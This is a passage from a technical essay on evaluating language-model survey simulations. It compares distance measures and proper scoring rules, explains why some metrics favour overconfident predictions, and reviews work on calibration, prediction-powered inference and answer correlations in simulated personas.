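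Any divergence that comes from a proper scoring rule passes the test for every k. Let s(F, G) be the average penalty for predicting F when answers follow G. The divergence that belongs to the rule is the extra penalty for not predicting the truth:

d(F, G) = s(F, G) − s(G, G)

If G is the shares in a sample of k answers, the first term is the average penalty of F over those answers. The second is the penalty the sample's own shares would have received, which is the same for every prediction, so only the first term affects their ranking. Because the rule is proper, each answer's expected penalty is lowest when F is the true distribution. KL divergence and the sum of squared differences between shares both belong to this family.

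Wasserstein and total variation do not. In example B with only one respondent, the expected distances are:

| Example B, one respondent | Predicting the true shares | Caricature |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Total variation | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The caricature scores better on both measures. The total variation distance to a single answer is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that answer, so it is equivalent to the linear score. Comparing whole distributions therefore doesn't avoid the problem its advocates wanted to escape when each prediction is scored against only one respondent.

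Surveying more people helps, but with a small sample, an exaggerated prediction can still score better than the correct one. Suppose 90% of a group would say yes and a survey asks five of its members. A model that predicts 100% has an expected error of 0.100, while a model that predicts the correct 90% has an expected error of 0.118. This happens because all five people say yes 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and in those cases the 100% prediction matches the survey result exactly.

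More generally, predicting the median of the possible results minimizes expected *absolute* error, while predicting their mean minimizes expected *squared* error. The mean of the survey result over many samples is the true share, but the median can be quite different when the sample is small, and in this example it is 100%.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give an example in which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With one observation, a model that always predicts 0.5 has an expected Wasserstein distance of 1/4, which is better than the true distribution's 1/3. For larger samples, they replaced the single value with k evenly spaced ones, which have slightly too little spread. In simulations, these predictions scored better than the true distribution for samples of up to 25. They conclude that the distance seems to encourage simulations with too little variation. At k = 25, though,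 the prediction is close to the true distribution, with a variance only 8% too low.

The size of the problem depends on which distance is used. When the true share is 60% and each prediction is compared with a single answer, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is lowest on average for a model that reports about 66%, a fairly mild exaggeration. The square root of the divergence is much worse, as its average is lowest for a model that reports 100%. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares, can also favour a wrong prediction. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found that when the true share is 25%, a prediction of 10% scores better than the true share for samples of 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10.

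### Which groups are at risk

Defenders of these distances can reply that the bias fades as the sample grows. The sample's shares approach the true shares, so the distance between them approaches zero. Since no distance is below zero, no other prediction can do better than the true shares in the limit. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove this under mild conditions, and it applies to Wasserstein, total variation and Jensen–Shannon distances. They still advise against relying on this result to rank models, because it is often hard to tell whether a sample is large enough.

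For a yes/no question, one can work out how large it has to be. On such a question, total variation and Wasserstein are the same, and predicting 100% beats the truth whenever the sample is more likely than not to be unanimous:

| True share giving the more common answer | Largest sample for which predicting 100% beats the truth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |
| 99% | 68 |

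In samples larger than these, the best-scoring prediction may still differ from the truth, but by less than one respondent's share of the sample, which is a third of a percentage point with 300 respondents. For yes/no questions, the bias is therefore a problem only in groups of a few people, or a few dozen if opinion is nearly unanimous. In nearly unanimous groups, it favours models that leave out a small minority altogether. For questions with longer response scales, the bias can remain a problem in larger samples, as the continuous example suggests.

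By this standard, most of *SimBench* has large enough samples. Its tests on specific groups use at least 300 respondents each, and most of its population datasets have hundreds or thousands of answers per question. The exceptions are a number-guessing game with about 10 answers per question and a set of gambles with about 17, which together supply 1,000 of the 7,167 population questions. A dataset on the safety of chatbot replies averages 72 answers per question, which is enough unless the raters nearly agree.

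Small samples also add noise that no model can predict. If a population is evenly split on a yes/no question and ten people answer, even a correct prediction of 50% will differ from the sample's result by 12 points on average. That is more than half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average distance on the population questions, so low scores on the number game and the gambles are partly due to small samples.

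Researchers who study narrow groups run into the problem sooner. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, divided respondents to the World Values Survey by country, sex, age and education. They compared three models with these groups on a single question, how important God is in people's lives, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured the differences by the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum, and accepted groups with as few as 10 respondents.

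To allow for chance, the researchers repeatedly resampled each group's answers and recalculated the distance. The 95% intervals were about 0.30 wide for the smallest groups and under 0.05 for groups of more than 300. To find the groups that a model represented worst, they ranked groups by the lower end of the interval, so that a small group wouldn't make the list by chance alone. This guards well against noise, but it doesn't remove the advantage of predictions with too little spread, because every resample has as few answers as the original.

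The bias matters most when models have similar scores, and it doesn't give a good score to a model that is confidently wrong. For American men aged 30 to 49 with medium education, the Polish model Bielik put 90% of its answers on 5, while 37% of the actual respondents answered 10. Its distance was still 0.365, even though its predictions were so concentrated.

The sample size that matters is the number of people behind each comparison, not the number in the whole study. A survey of 10,000 people provides a large sample if a model predicts the overall share giving each answer. If the model makes a separate prediction for each person and the researcher averages the 10,000 distances, each distance has a sample of one. Adding more people then makes the average more precise, but the caricature still scores best. A study that starts with large groups can approach this case as it adds characteristics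 to its descriptions. *SimBench* used only one characteristic at a time in its group tests because combining several would have left too few people in each group.

### The Cramér distance

There is a simple remedy for ordered scales: square the differences between the cumulative shares instead of taking their absolute values.

C(P, Q) = Σ (F_P(j) − F_Q(j))², summed over j = 1 to N − 1.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend the integrated quadratic distance. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) call it the *Cramér distance* in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*. It comes from a proper scoring rule (the ranked probability score, for survey scales), so it is k-proper for every sample size.

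In example B with one respondent, the expected Cramér distance is 0.60 for the true shares and 0.80 for the caricature, so the true shares correctly get the better score. With five respondents and a true share of 90%, it is 0.018 for the true share and 0.028 for a prediction of 100%. The Cramér distance also grows as predictions move further from the actual answers on the response scale, which is the property for which Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance. If everyone answers "a great deal", the Cramér distance is 1 for a model that puts everyone on "a fair amount" and 3 for one that puts everyone on "not at all".

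Bellemare and colleagues came to the problem through training neural networks, which usually learn from small samples of data called batches. They prove that minimising the Wasserstein distance to such samples generally leads to the wrong answer. They also prove that for any sample size, there is some divided population for which the best-scoring prediction is complete unanimity. With 100 respondents, a split of 99.4% to 0.6% is enough.

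"The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients" reports an experiment in which networks predicted the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, as a probability distribution. The network trained on the Wasserstein distance did markedly worse than the one trained on the Cramér distance, which was ahead even when the results were measured by Wasserstein distance. Anyone who uses the Wasserstein distance to train a model on small batches of survey responses should expect the same problem.

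The Cramér distance is harder to interpret than the Wasserstein distance. A Wasserstein distance of 0.8 means that simulated answers would have to move 0.8 steps on average to match the human answers, while the corresponding Cramér distance, 0.20, has no simple interpretation. Researchers lose little by reporting Wasserstein or total variation when they have several hundred respondents per group. If they have only ten, it is safer to rank models by the Cramér distance, or by the squared differences between shares if the options have no order.

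## The case for proper scoring rules

Researchers can also grade predictions one person at a time with the proper scoring rules behind the Cramér distance and the squared distance between shares. Each rule gives a penalty based on the distribution a model predicts for a person and the answer that person gave. Supporters of these rules argue that the average penalty can serve the same purpose as a distance, including distinguishing the three models in example A, without a separate calculation of the group's shares.

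The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and then forecast something they didn't expect. His remedy, now called the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. It runs from 0 for a forecaster who is certain and right to 2 for one who is certain and wrong. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Giving rain a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42, and announcing "no rain" every time would have scored 0.60. A forecaster with no skill therefore does best to state the usual frequencies. The caricature in example A instead does what Brier called "categorically forecasting the most frequent class on every occasion".

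In *Rational Decisions* (1952), I. J. Good suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned a connection with information theory. The log score dates back at least to that paper. According to the short history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), John McCarthy in 1956 found the general form of proper rules for questions with a finite number of options, and Leonard Savage in 1971 made proper rules part of the foundations of subjective probability. The standard modern treatment is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 report that became a journal article in 2007.

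### The definition as a picture

Write p for the true shares of the answers and q for the predicted distribution. Let s(q, i) be the penalty if a model predicts q and the person chooses option i. The expected penalty is then

s(q, p) = Σ pᵢ s(q, i).

In these symbols, a rule is proper if s(p, p) ≤ s(q, p) for every p and q, and strictly proper if equality holds only when q = p. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards instead of penalties, so their inequality is reversed.

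For a yes/no question, a graph can show this, with the true share of "yes" on the horizontal axis and the expected penalty on the vertical axis. Any fixed prediction gives a straight line, because its expected penalty is the average of its penalties for "yes" and "no", weighted by the true share of each answer. Under the Brier score, a prediction of 90% "yes" gets a penalty of 0.02 if the person says yes and 1.62 if the person says no, so its line falls from 1.62 where nobody says yes to 0.02 where everybody does.

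Each possible prediction has its own line, and at any true share the best prediction is the one with the lowest line. The rule is proper if predicting the true share always gives that lowest line. For the Brier score, the lowest points form the dome-shaped curve 2p(1 − p), where p is the true share of "yes". The curve rises from 0 at either end to 0.5 in the middle. The line for a prediction of 90% touches the curve at 90% and lies above it everywhere else.

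The construction also works in reverse: any dome, meaning any concave curve, gives a proper scoring rule. For each possible prediction, the penalties for "no" and "yes" are the heights of the dome's tangent at the left and right edges. A tangent to a dome never falls below it, so no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the true share. If the dome has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule arises in this way, for any number of options. With rewards instead of penalties, the dome becomes a bowl, which is why researchers refer to convex functions.

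Top-answer accuracy fits the same picture if we treat the chance of being wrong as the penalty. Its curve has two straight sides that meet at a peak at 50%. All predictions above 50% share the same line, so they tie. The linear score is the probability a model gave to the person's answer. As a penalty, it gives a truthful prediction the same expected value as the Brier score does, 2p(1 − p), but its lines aren't tangent to the dome. The line for 90% cuts through the dome, so when the true share is 60%, predicting 90% gets an expected penalty of 0.42, lower than the 0.48 for the truthful prediction.

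### From single answers to a distance

The height of the dome is the penalty that remains even for a perfect prediction. The gap between the dome and a model's line is the extra penalty for predicting the wrong shares. For the log and Brier scores, both penalties have simple formulas.

The log score is −ln qᵢ if the person chooses option i. Its expected value is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ gives

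expected log score = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first term is the *entropy* of the true answers, which measures how divided people are and doesn't depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print it with the prediction first, but the log score requires the truth first, because people's actual answers determine how often each penalty occurs. If we compare a prediction with a single respondent, the prediction-first version is infinite for any model that gives some probability to an answer the respondent didn't choose.

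For the Brier score, suppose again that the person chooses option i. The penalty is (1 − qᵢ)² plus the squares of the other predicted probabilities, which simplifies to 1 − 2qᵢ + Σ qⱼ². Averaging over people's answers gives 1 − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ + Σ qᵢ². Adding and subtracting Σ pᵢ² then gives

expected Brier score = (1 − Σ pᵢ²) + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

The part in brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen members of the group disagree. The rest is the squared distance between the predicted and true shares.

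| Example A | Brier score | Part due to distance | Log score | Part due to KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful model (60/40) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.673 | 0 |
| Coin flip (50/50) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| Overconfident model (90/10) | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.984 | 0.311 |
| Caricature (100/0) | 0.80 | 0.32 | infinite | infinite |

Both scores rank the overconfident model below a 50/50 prediction, even though the model predicts the correct majority. Under either rule, a model that predicts more than about 70% "yes" scores worse than 50/50.

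An overconfident model can be worse than a coin flip for someone who acts on its predictions. Suppose a campaign that phones people for donations gains 1 from calling a supporter and loses 4 from calling anyone else, so a call is worthwhile only if the chance of support is above 80%. If 60% of people are supporters and a model puts the chance at 90%, the campaign calls everybody and loses an average of 1 per call (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4). If it used a coin flip's 50% instead, it would call nobody and lose nothing.

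A campaign that loses more from one kind of mistake than the other would have a different threshold. According to a result by Mark Schervish that Gneiting and Raftery discuss, a proper score for yes/no questions is, under mild conditions, a weighted sum of the losses at every possible threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, top-answer accuracy puts all the weight on 50%, and other proper scores distribute it differently. Accuracy is therefore the right score for someone who knows their threshold is 50%, like the campaign with two leaflets. Benchmark designers usually don't know what readers will use a model for, so they have good reason to cover other thresholds too.

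#### One person at a time

Suppose ten members of the group in example A answer, six saying yes and four saying no. The overconfident model scores 0.02 for each yes and 1.62 for each no, an average of 0.66. This is the figure in the table, and calculating it this way doesn't require the group's shares. When each model makes the same prediction for everyone, this average ranks models in the same order as the squared distance to the observed shares, because the two differ only by a number that is the same for all models.

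The individual method still works when a model makes a different prediction for each person. If each person has their own distribution of answers, like the graduate student who might answer differently on different occasions, a model's expected average Brier score is the average squared distance between its predictions and those distributions, plus an unavoidable part that is the same for every model. The difference between two models' scores therefore estimates the difference between their average squared distances, even though nobody can observe the personal distributions and one answer per person can't reveal everything about them. Averaging total variation or Wasserstein distances to single answers doesn't provide such an estimate, which is why the caricature came first on both.

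#### Reading the number

A perfect prediction has a Brier score of 0.48 in example A but 0.18 on a question that people answer 90 to 10. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. For opinions, that means the same questions put to the same people.

An obvious solution is to express a score as an improvement on some baseline, which meteorologists call a *skill score*. Skill scores are generally improper, even when they use a proper rule. Suppose the baseline predicts 90% "yes" for the group in example A, and a researcher divides each person's Brier score by the baseline's score for the same person. A model then gets the best expected result by predicting 99% "yes", because the baseline's penalty for people who say yes is so small (0.02) that dividing by it greatly magnifies even a modest error on them. Dividing the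 average score by the baseline's average largely solves this when there are many predictions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of misstating the probabilities fades as their number grows. Equal shares are a safe baseline for the Brier score with either method, since they get the same penalty whichever option a person chooses.

### Calibration isn't enough

Murphy also showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts:

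Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

They are calculated by grouping people who received the same prediction from the model. *Calibration error* is the average squared distance between each prediction and the actual shares of answers in its group. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between those actual shares and the shares in the whole population, so it measures how well the predictions separate people who tend to answer differently. *Uncertainty* is 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of the whole population that gave each answer, so it doesn't depend on the model. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score can be split into terms of this kind.

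Suppose a population consists of two halves of equal size. In the first half 80% would say yes, in the second 40%, and overall 60%. Three models make predictions:

| Predicted "yes" in each half | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 80% and 40% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

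Calibration alone doesn't distinguish the model that predicts 60% for everyone from the one that predicts 80% and 40%. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster departs from the middle of the range.

The model that predicts 100% and 0% separates the halves as well as the best model does. It is right about 70% of people, compared with 60% for the model that makes the same prediction for everyone, so it ranks above that model on top-answer accuracy. It ranks below that model on the Brier score. Both rankings make sense, because the 100% and 0% model has useful information about who differs from whom, but anyone who took its probabilities literally would be badly misled.

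A researcher who has some real answers can fix this kind of failure. Replacing the model's 100% with 80% and its 0% with 40% lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.40. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that the best possible adjustment of this kind removes the calibration error and nothing else. No adjustment could improve the model that predicts 60% for everyone, because its predictions contain no information about which half a person belongs to. Reporting the parts separately is useful because researchers can correct a high calibration error with some survey data, but low resolution requires a better model or a better description of the people.

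This kind of overconfidence is not new. Brier looked at 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time.

#### A test on the World Values Survey

Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, used proper scores to test predictions of people's values. They started with 2,058 personas based on real Americans and asked GPT-5-mini how likely each persona was to choose each of the four answers to each of 91 questions from the World Values Survey. For each new respondent, their program gave more weight to the personas that best fitted the respondent's answers so far. It then predicted the respondent's answers to five other questions from the weighted average of all the personas' probabilities.

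Given a respondent's answers to the other 86 questions, the program had an average log score of about 0.98 (lower is better), compared with 1.39 for giving each answer a 25% chance. The researchers also tried replacing each persona's distribution with its single most likely answer, plus a 10% chance of one of the others. This raised the log score to 1.47, which is worse than equal chances. With a 30% chance of another answer, the score was 1.17. Sharpening the original distributions also worsened the score, to 1.09, and flattening them worsened it to 1.07, so GPT-5-mini's stated probabilities were fairly well judged for this purpose.

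Overconfidence in the final predictions causes only part of the damage. Near-certain personas also made the program settle on one persona too early, after which new answers could hardly change that choice. Still, the experiment shows how much a simulation can lose if it keeps only each persona's most likely answer, which is what a persona prompt at temperature zero returns.

### Scoring a simulator that only gives answers

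Proper scores require probabilities, but persona prompting usually produces single answers. The share of each answer across n repeated prompts can serve as the predicted distribution, but chance variation in these shares adds an average of (1 − Σ qᵢ²)/n to the Brier score. This penalty is zero for a caricature, which always gives the same answer, and largest for a model with varied answers. With a single draw per person, the faithful model in example A scores 0.96 and the caricature 0.80, so the caricature wrongly ranks higher. Ten draws make the penalty much smaller, but a model that says yes 61% of the time would still score slightly better than the faithful model, which says yes 60% of the time.

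There is an exact way to remove this error. In the expected Brier score, 1 − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ + Σ qᵢ², the first sum is the sampled-match rate and the second is the chance that two independent answers from the model agree. Let X and X′ be two answers from the model and Y the person's answer, and let a square bracket be 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

1 + [X = X′] − 2[X = Y]

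is an unbiased estimate of the model's Brier score: its average over many people approaches the score the model would have got if we had known its probabilities.

| Example A | Chance that two draws agree | Sampled-match rate | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful model | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Overconfident model | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Caricature | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Subtracting twice the sampled-match rate gives the caricature an advantage, but the charge for agreeing with itself more than cancels it out.

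*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses a slightly better version of the formula, which compares both draws with the real outcome: 1 + [X = X′] − [X = Y] − [X′ = Y]. The paper defines the score as a reward, so its signs are reversed. Such a formula was necessary because the paper's language model writes several tokens at once and doesn't provide probabilities. To check the method, the paper tests it on ordinary language models, whose log scores can be calculated directly. A combined measure based on the two-draw estimate, covering sequences of one to four tokens, had a correlation of −0.966 with the log score across models and stages of training. The correlation is negative because higher is better on one measure and lower is better on the other.

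Even the better version is noisier than a Brier score calculated from known probabilities. For the faithful model in example A, it needs about 19 times as many people to give an equally precise average. With 1,000 people, its standard error is about 0.027, which is small enough to distinguish the faithful model from the overconfident one, whose expected score is 0.18 higher, but not from a coin flip, whose expected score is only 0.02 higher. Researchers can reduce the noise by drawing more answers per person and averaging the formula over all the pairs.

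The draws must also be independent. A prompt that asks for 30 people's answers at once doesn't produce independent draws, because each answer is conditioned on the ones before it. At temperature zero the two draws always agree, so the formula correctly scores the simulator as one that gives everyone the same answer, whatever its underlying probabilities were.

Gneiting and Raftery give a general form of this method that also covers ordered scales. For those scales, the estimate is |X − Y| − ½|X − X′|, where X and X′ are two simulated answers and Y is the person's answer. In example B, its expected value is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.60 for the faithful model and 0.80 for the caricature, the same as the expected Cramér distances to a single respondent. The log score has no comparable formula because the person's answer may never appear among the simulated answers.

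### Predictions without beliefs

Brier, Good and Savage were concerned with human forecasters, who might misreport their opinions about the future to get a better score. It is far from clear that a language model has any opinions to misreport. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that studies of people can assume that their subjects prefer more money to less. It is hard to justify assuming that a language model has this preference, or that it would believe a promise of a reward. If proper scores serve only to make forecasters honest, it may seem odd to apply them to a machine with no stake in the result.

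Encouraging honesty is only one use of a proper score. Gneiting and Raftery distinguish *elicitation*, where the score encourages a forecaster to be careful and honest, from *evaluation*, where it measures the quality of forecasts and ranks the methods that produced them. The identities for the log and Brier scores involve only the true and predicted shares, so they hold however the prediction was made, even if it is a table of old survey results. An improper score does harm in evaluation even when nobody is dishonest, because it ranks the wrong model first. Incentives matter when developers train a model on a score, but training pushes the model towards whatever gets the lowest penalty, whether or not the model has beliefs.

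A more practical worry is that a model may not act on the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues tested this with four medical diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They gave 200 cases per task to GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate one, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

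In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choice helped predict who was really ill, even after accounting for its stated probability. So the choices reflected information that the stated probabilities left out, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't change this.

The gap was mostly small. The researchers predicted the patients' true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's choice as a predictor. This reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models, and for two of those three the margin of error included zero. The models' choices also mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, Llama on fever.

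The researchers also told the models that they would be scored by mean squared error, a proper scoring rule. This changed the probabilities stated by both versions of GPT-5 and by DeepSeek-R1 about as much as asking the same question again did. It changed Llama's probabilities considerably more. Announcing a proper score seems to have very little effect, at least on the stronger models, which supports using these scores to evaluate predictions rather than as an incentive.

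These were diagnoses, which have right answers, and a model may behave differently when it predicts opinions. If the same gap exists for opinions, a proper score will still correctly grade the distribution a model states, but it may understate how well the model could predict with another prompt. A researcher who gets a poor score from stated distributions could ask the same model for individual answers and score those with the two-draw formula. Both results are Brier scores, so they can be compared.

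## The case for testing the use instead of the score

Most people who simulate a survey want more than a prediction for a single question. A campaign wants to know which message works, a political scientist how far two parties differ, and a bank how many of its customers have two kinds of debt at once. According to the fourth view, no score on separate questions shows that simulated answers will be accurate about such things, so researchers should test the conclusion they want to draw.

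In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) made digital twins with six language models and tested how many of 16 well-known effects from research on judgement the twins reproduced. DeepSeek V3-0324 predicted individual answers most accurately, at 72.0%, but reproduced 7 effects, fewer than the 11 reproduced by the less accurate DeepSeek V4-Flash. One task asked how many African countries there are. People's estimates are usually influenced by a number they have just seen, but most of the models hardly reacted to that number and often gave the correct answer, 54.

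### Why resemblance isn't enough

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, from confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis. They see little danger in exploratory simulations, where a researcher tries many designs on a model and then runs the most promising ones with people. They object when a researcher shows that a model matches human data in some cases and then treats the model's answers to new questions as if people had given them.

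They draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions that would make this substitution safe. The test material must not have been in the model's training data, because the model's results on it would then overstate how well it does on new questions. The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the study is about, which is much harder to establish.

Errors that cancel out in the total can still distort a comparison between groups. Suppose half of 100 Democrats and half of 100 Republicans support a policy. A model mislabels 10 Democrats as supporters and 10 Republicans as opponents, and makes no other errors. It is right about 90% of the people but shows a 20-point gap between the parties that doesn't exist. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on predicted labels with 90% accuracy contained the true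 value only about 40% of the time.

Published replications have a similar problem. The largest one that Hullman and colleagues cite covered 156 experiments in psychology and management. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would probably trust the simulation. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

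### Combining simulated and real answers

Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration* for confirmatory research. The term is unrelated to calibrated probabilities. It means using a sample of real answers to correct for the model's errors. One version, *prediction-powered inference*, estimates an average as

human average + λ × (average prediction for a large group − average prediction for the people surveyed).

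Suppose 55% of 1,000 respondents say yes. The model's average prediction is 70% for these respondents and 68% for a much larger sample of the population. The respondents seem slightly more inclined to say yes than the population, so with λ = 1 the estimate becomes 53%. The model is about 15 points too high, but the same error is in both averages and cancels out.

If the larger group is very large and λ has its best value, the estimate's variance is 1 − R² times that of the survey alone, where R is the correlation between predictions and answers. Adding the predictions then makes a survey of n people as precise as an ordinary survey of n/(1 − R²) people.

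For this use, a model can be valuable despite a poor Brier score. In the population where 80% of one half and 40% of the other would say yes, a model that predicts these rates has an R² of 1/6, which makes 1,000 respondents worth 1,200. A model that predicts 100% and 0% is just as useful when λ is 0.4, but with λ = 1 it would make 1,000 respondents worth only about 830. Its Brier score is worse than that of predicting 60% for everybody, yet the 60% prediction adds nothing, because it doesn't vary.

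The gains so far are small. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) tested the method on 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, with census data on more than three million people as the larger group. When estimating averages, conventional statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and the best language models increased it by less than 3%. Hullman and colleagues report gains of up to 14% in other studies. In one of those, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275.

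Wei and Zhu found that gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age, education and race. Predictions can correlate well with the answers and still contain little information about that difference. Language models have a clearer advantage when a question is new and has no past answers to train on. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions were about as good as those of a conventional model trained on 1,000 people's answers.

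### How many simulated respondents?

Prediction-powered inference requires some human answers to the question under study. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) addresses the case where there are none, but people have answered similar questions.

In their example, 40% of people would say yes to a question, but the model's simulated respondents say yes 60% of the time. With 10 simulated respondents, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 90%, which includes the true 40%. With 100 it runs from about 50% to 70%, and with 10,000 from 59% to 61%. Adding respondents gives a more precise estimate of the model's average, but that average is wrong, so the interval looks more trustworthy as it narrows even though it soon excludes the true figure.

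Their remedy is to limit the number of simulated respondents, k, according to how well the model did on the earlier questions:

1. For each earlier question, simulate many answers and calculate a confidence interval from the first k of them, for every possible k.
2. For each k, count how often the human average falls outside the interval.
3. Choose the largest k for which this happens on no more than 2.5% of the questions, provided that every smaller k also passes.

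The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages are only estimates. When an interval misses the true average, the human sample's average has roughly an even chance of lying even further from the interval, so the observed misses include at least about half of the real ones. The researchers also widen every interval by a constant factor, because a biased model's intervals might otherwise miss too often at any k.

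If the new question is drawn at random from the same source as m earlier ones, the interval contains the true average with a probability of at least about 95% − √(2/m), or 85% with 200 earlier questions. The guarantee holds for any model, because a poor one gets a small k and a wide interval. But it is an average over questions, so it doesn't cover a new question that is unlike the old ones.

Huang and colleagues also interpret k as the number of real people the model is equivalent to. For yes/no questions, k is roughly inversely proportional to a high percentile, across questions, of (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where p is the true share and q the simulated one. This quantity is 1 for the overconfident model in example A and infinite for the caricature. So k also measures distance on separate questions, though in a much more useful unit than most such measures. It tests one use, estimating the answer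 to a single question, and doesn't show whether the model combines answers correctly.

### Right shares, wrong combinations

Suppose half of a group has credit-card debt and the same half has a car loan. A model that assigns each debt independently to a random half of the group gets both shares right, but it puts the share with both debts at 25% instead of 50%. Scoring the two questions separately cannot reveal this error.

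In *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option, on questions from Pew surveys. For each simulated person, Jev generated an answer about credit-card debt and then used it to predict whether that person had a car loan. In the resulting population, 16.1% had both debts, compared with 28.0% of the real respondents. The survey's separate shares for each debt are consistent with any overlap from 0% to 40.6%, so they don't determine how many people have both.

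The order of the questions also changed the simulated population. When Jev predicted the car loan first, 8.8% of the simulated people would have to change their combination of answers to match the original population. The two populations can't both be right, and detecting the disagreement requires no human data.

#### Answers that fit together too well

Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared how answers to different survey questions correlate in language models and in people. Four small language models answered 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. Each conversation covered the full questionnaire and counted as one respondent. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across a model's conversations and once across the people in a country. The *self-correlation distance*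 measures how much the two sets of correlations differ.

Mistral matched the average American answers best when it explained its reasoning before each answer. The mean squared difference between its averages and the Americans' was then 0.022, within the range of differences between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the distances between human populations were 0.64 to 0.95. LLaMA 3 was further from the American averages (0.059) but had a smaller self-correlation distance (1.29).

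Even the two measures that treat questions separately often disagreed. The correlation between the mean squared difference and the KL divergence was 0.465 across all models, languages and countries, and only 0.276 for LLaMA 3. Libovický calls the relation weak in the abstract, though the two measures ranked the results fairly similarly overall (a rank correlation of 0.717). Some disagreement is inevitable because the mean squared difference compares only averages. The caricature in example B has the right average, so its mean squared difference is zero, but its KL divergence is infinite.

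Libovický's models had no descriptions of different people, so their conversations differed only by chance, and it isn't surprising that they failed to reproduce the differences between real respondents. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three newer models the demographics, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. The models' opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The most advanced model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did worst.

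Researchers often try to make personas more varied by raising the temperature, adding life stories or telling the model to avoid stereotypes. On one survey, Bang and colleagues found that this brought the correlations in the model Qwen's answers closer to the human ones, but mainly by making the answers more random. The correlation between a persona's answers on two occasions was only 33% to 59% of the human figure. A simulated panel would therefore show a lot of opinion change that never happened. Personas switched sides on an issue in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for people over ten days.

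Bang and colleagues then sharpened the personas' answer probabilities, much as a lower temperature would, until the answers were about as consistent as people's. Within each party, the personas' answers collapsed onto the most common pattern. The error in the correlations rose from between 1.46 and 1.87 to between 2.24 and 2.54, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. They had adjusted every simulation to match the same survey shares within each party, so even comparing separate questions party by party could not have shown which simulation was better.

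Their own method gives each persona lasting quirks, such as a low interest in politics or more liberal views on taxes than most of the party. With Qwen, it reached 95% of human consistency and a correlation error of 1.68. This suggests that the personas had lacked stable differences between members of the same party, which adding randomness can't create.

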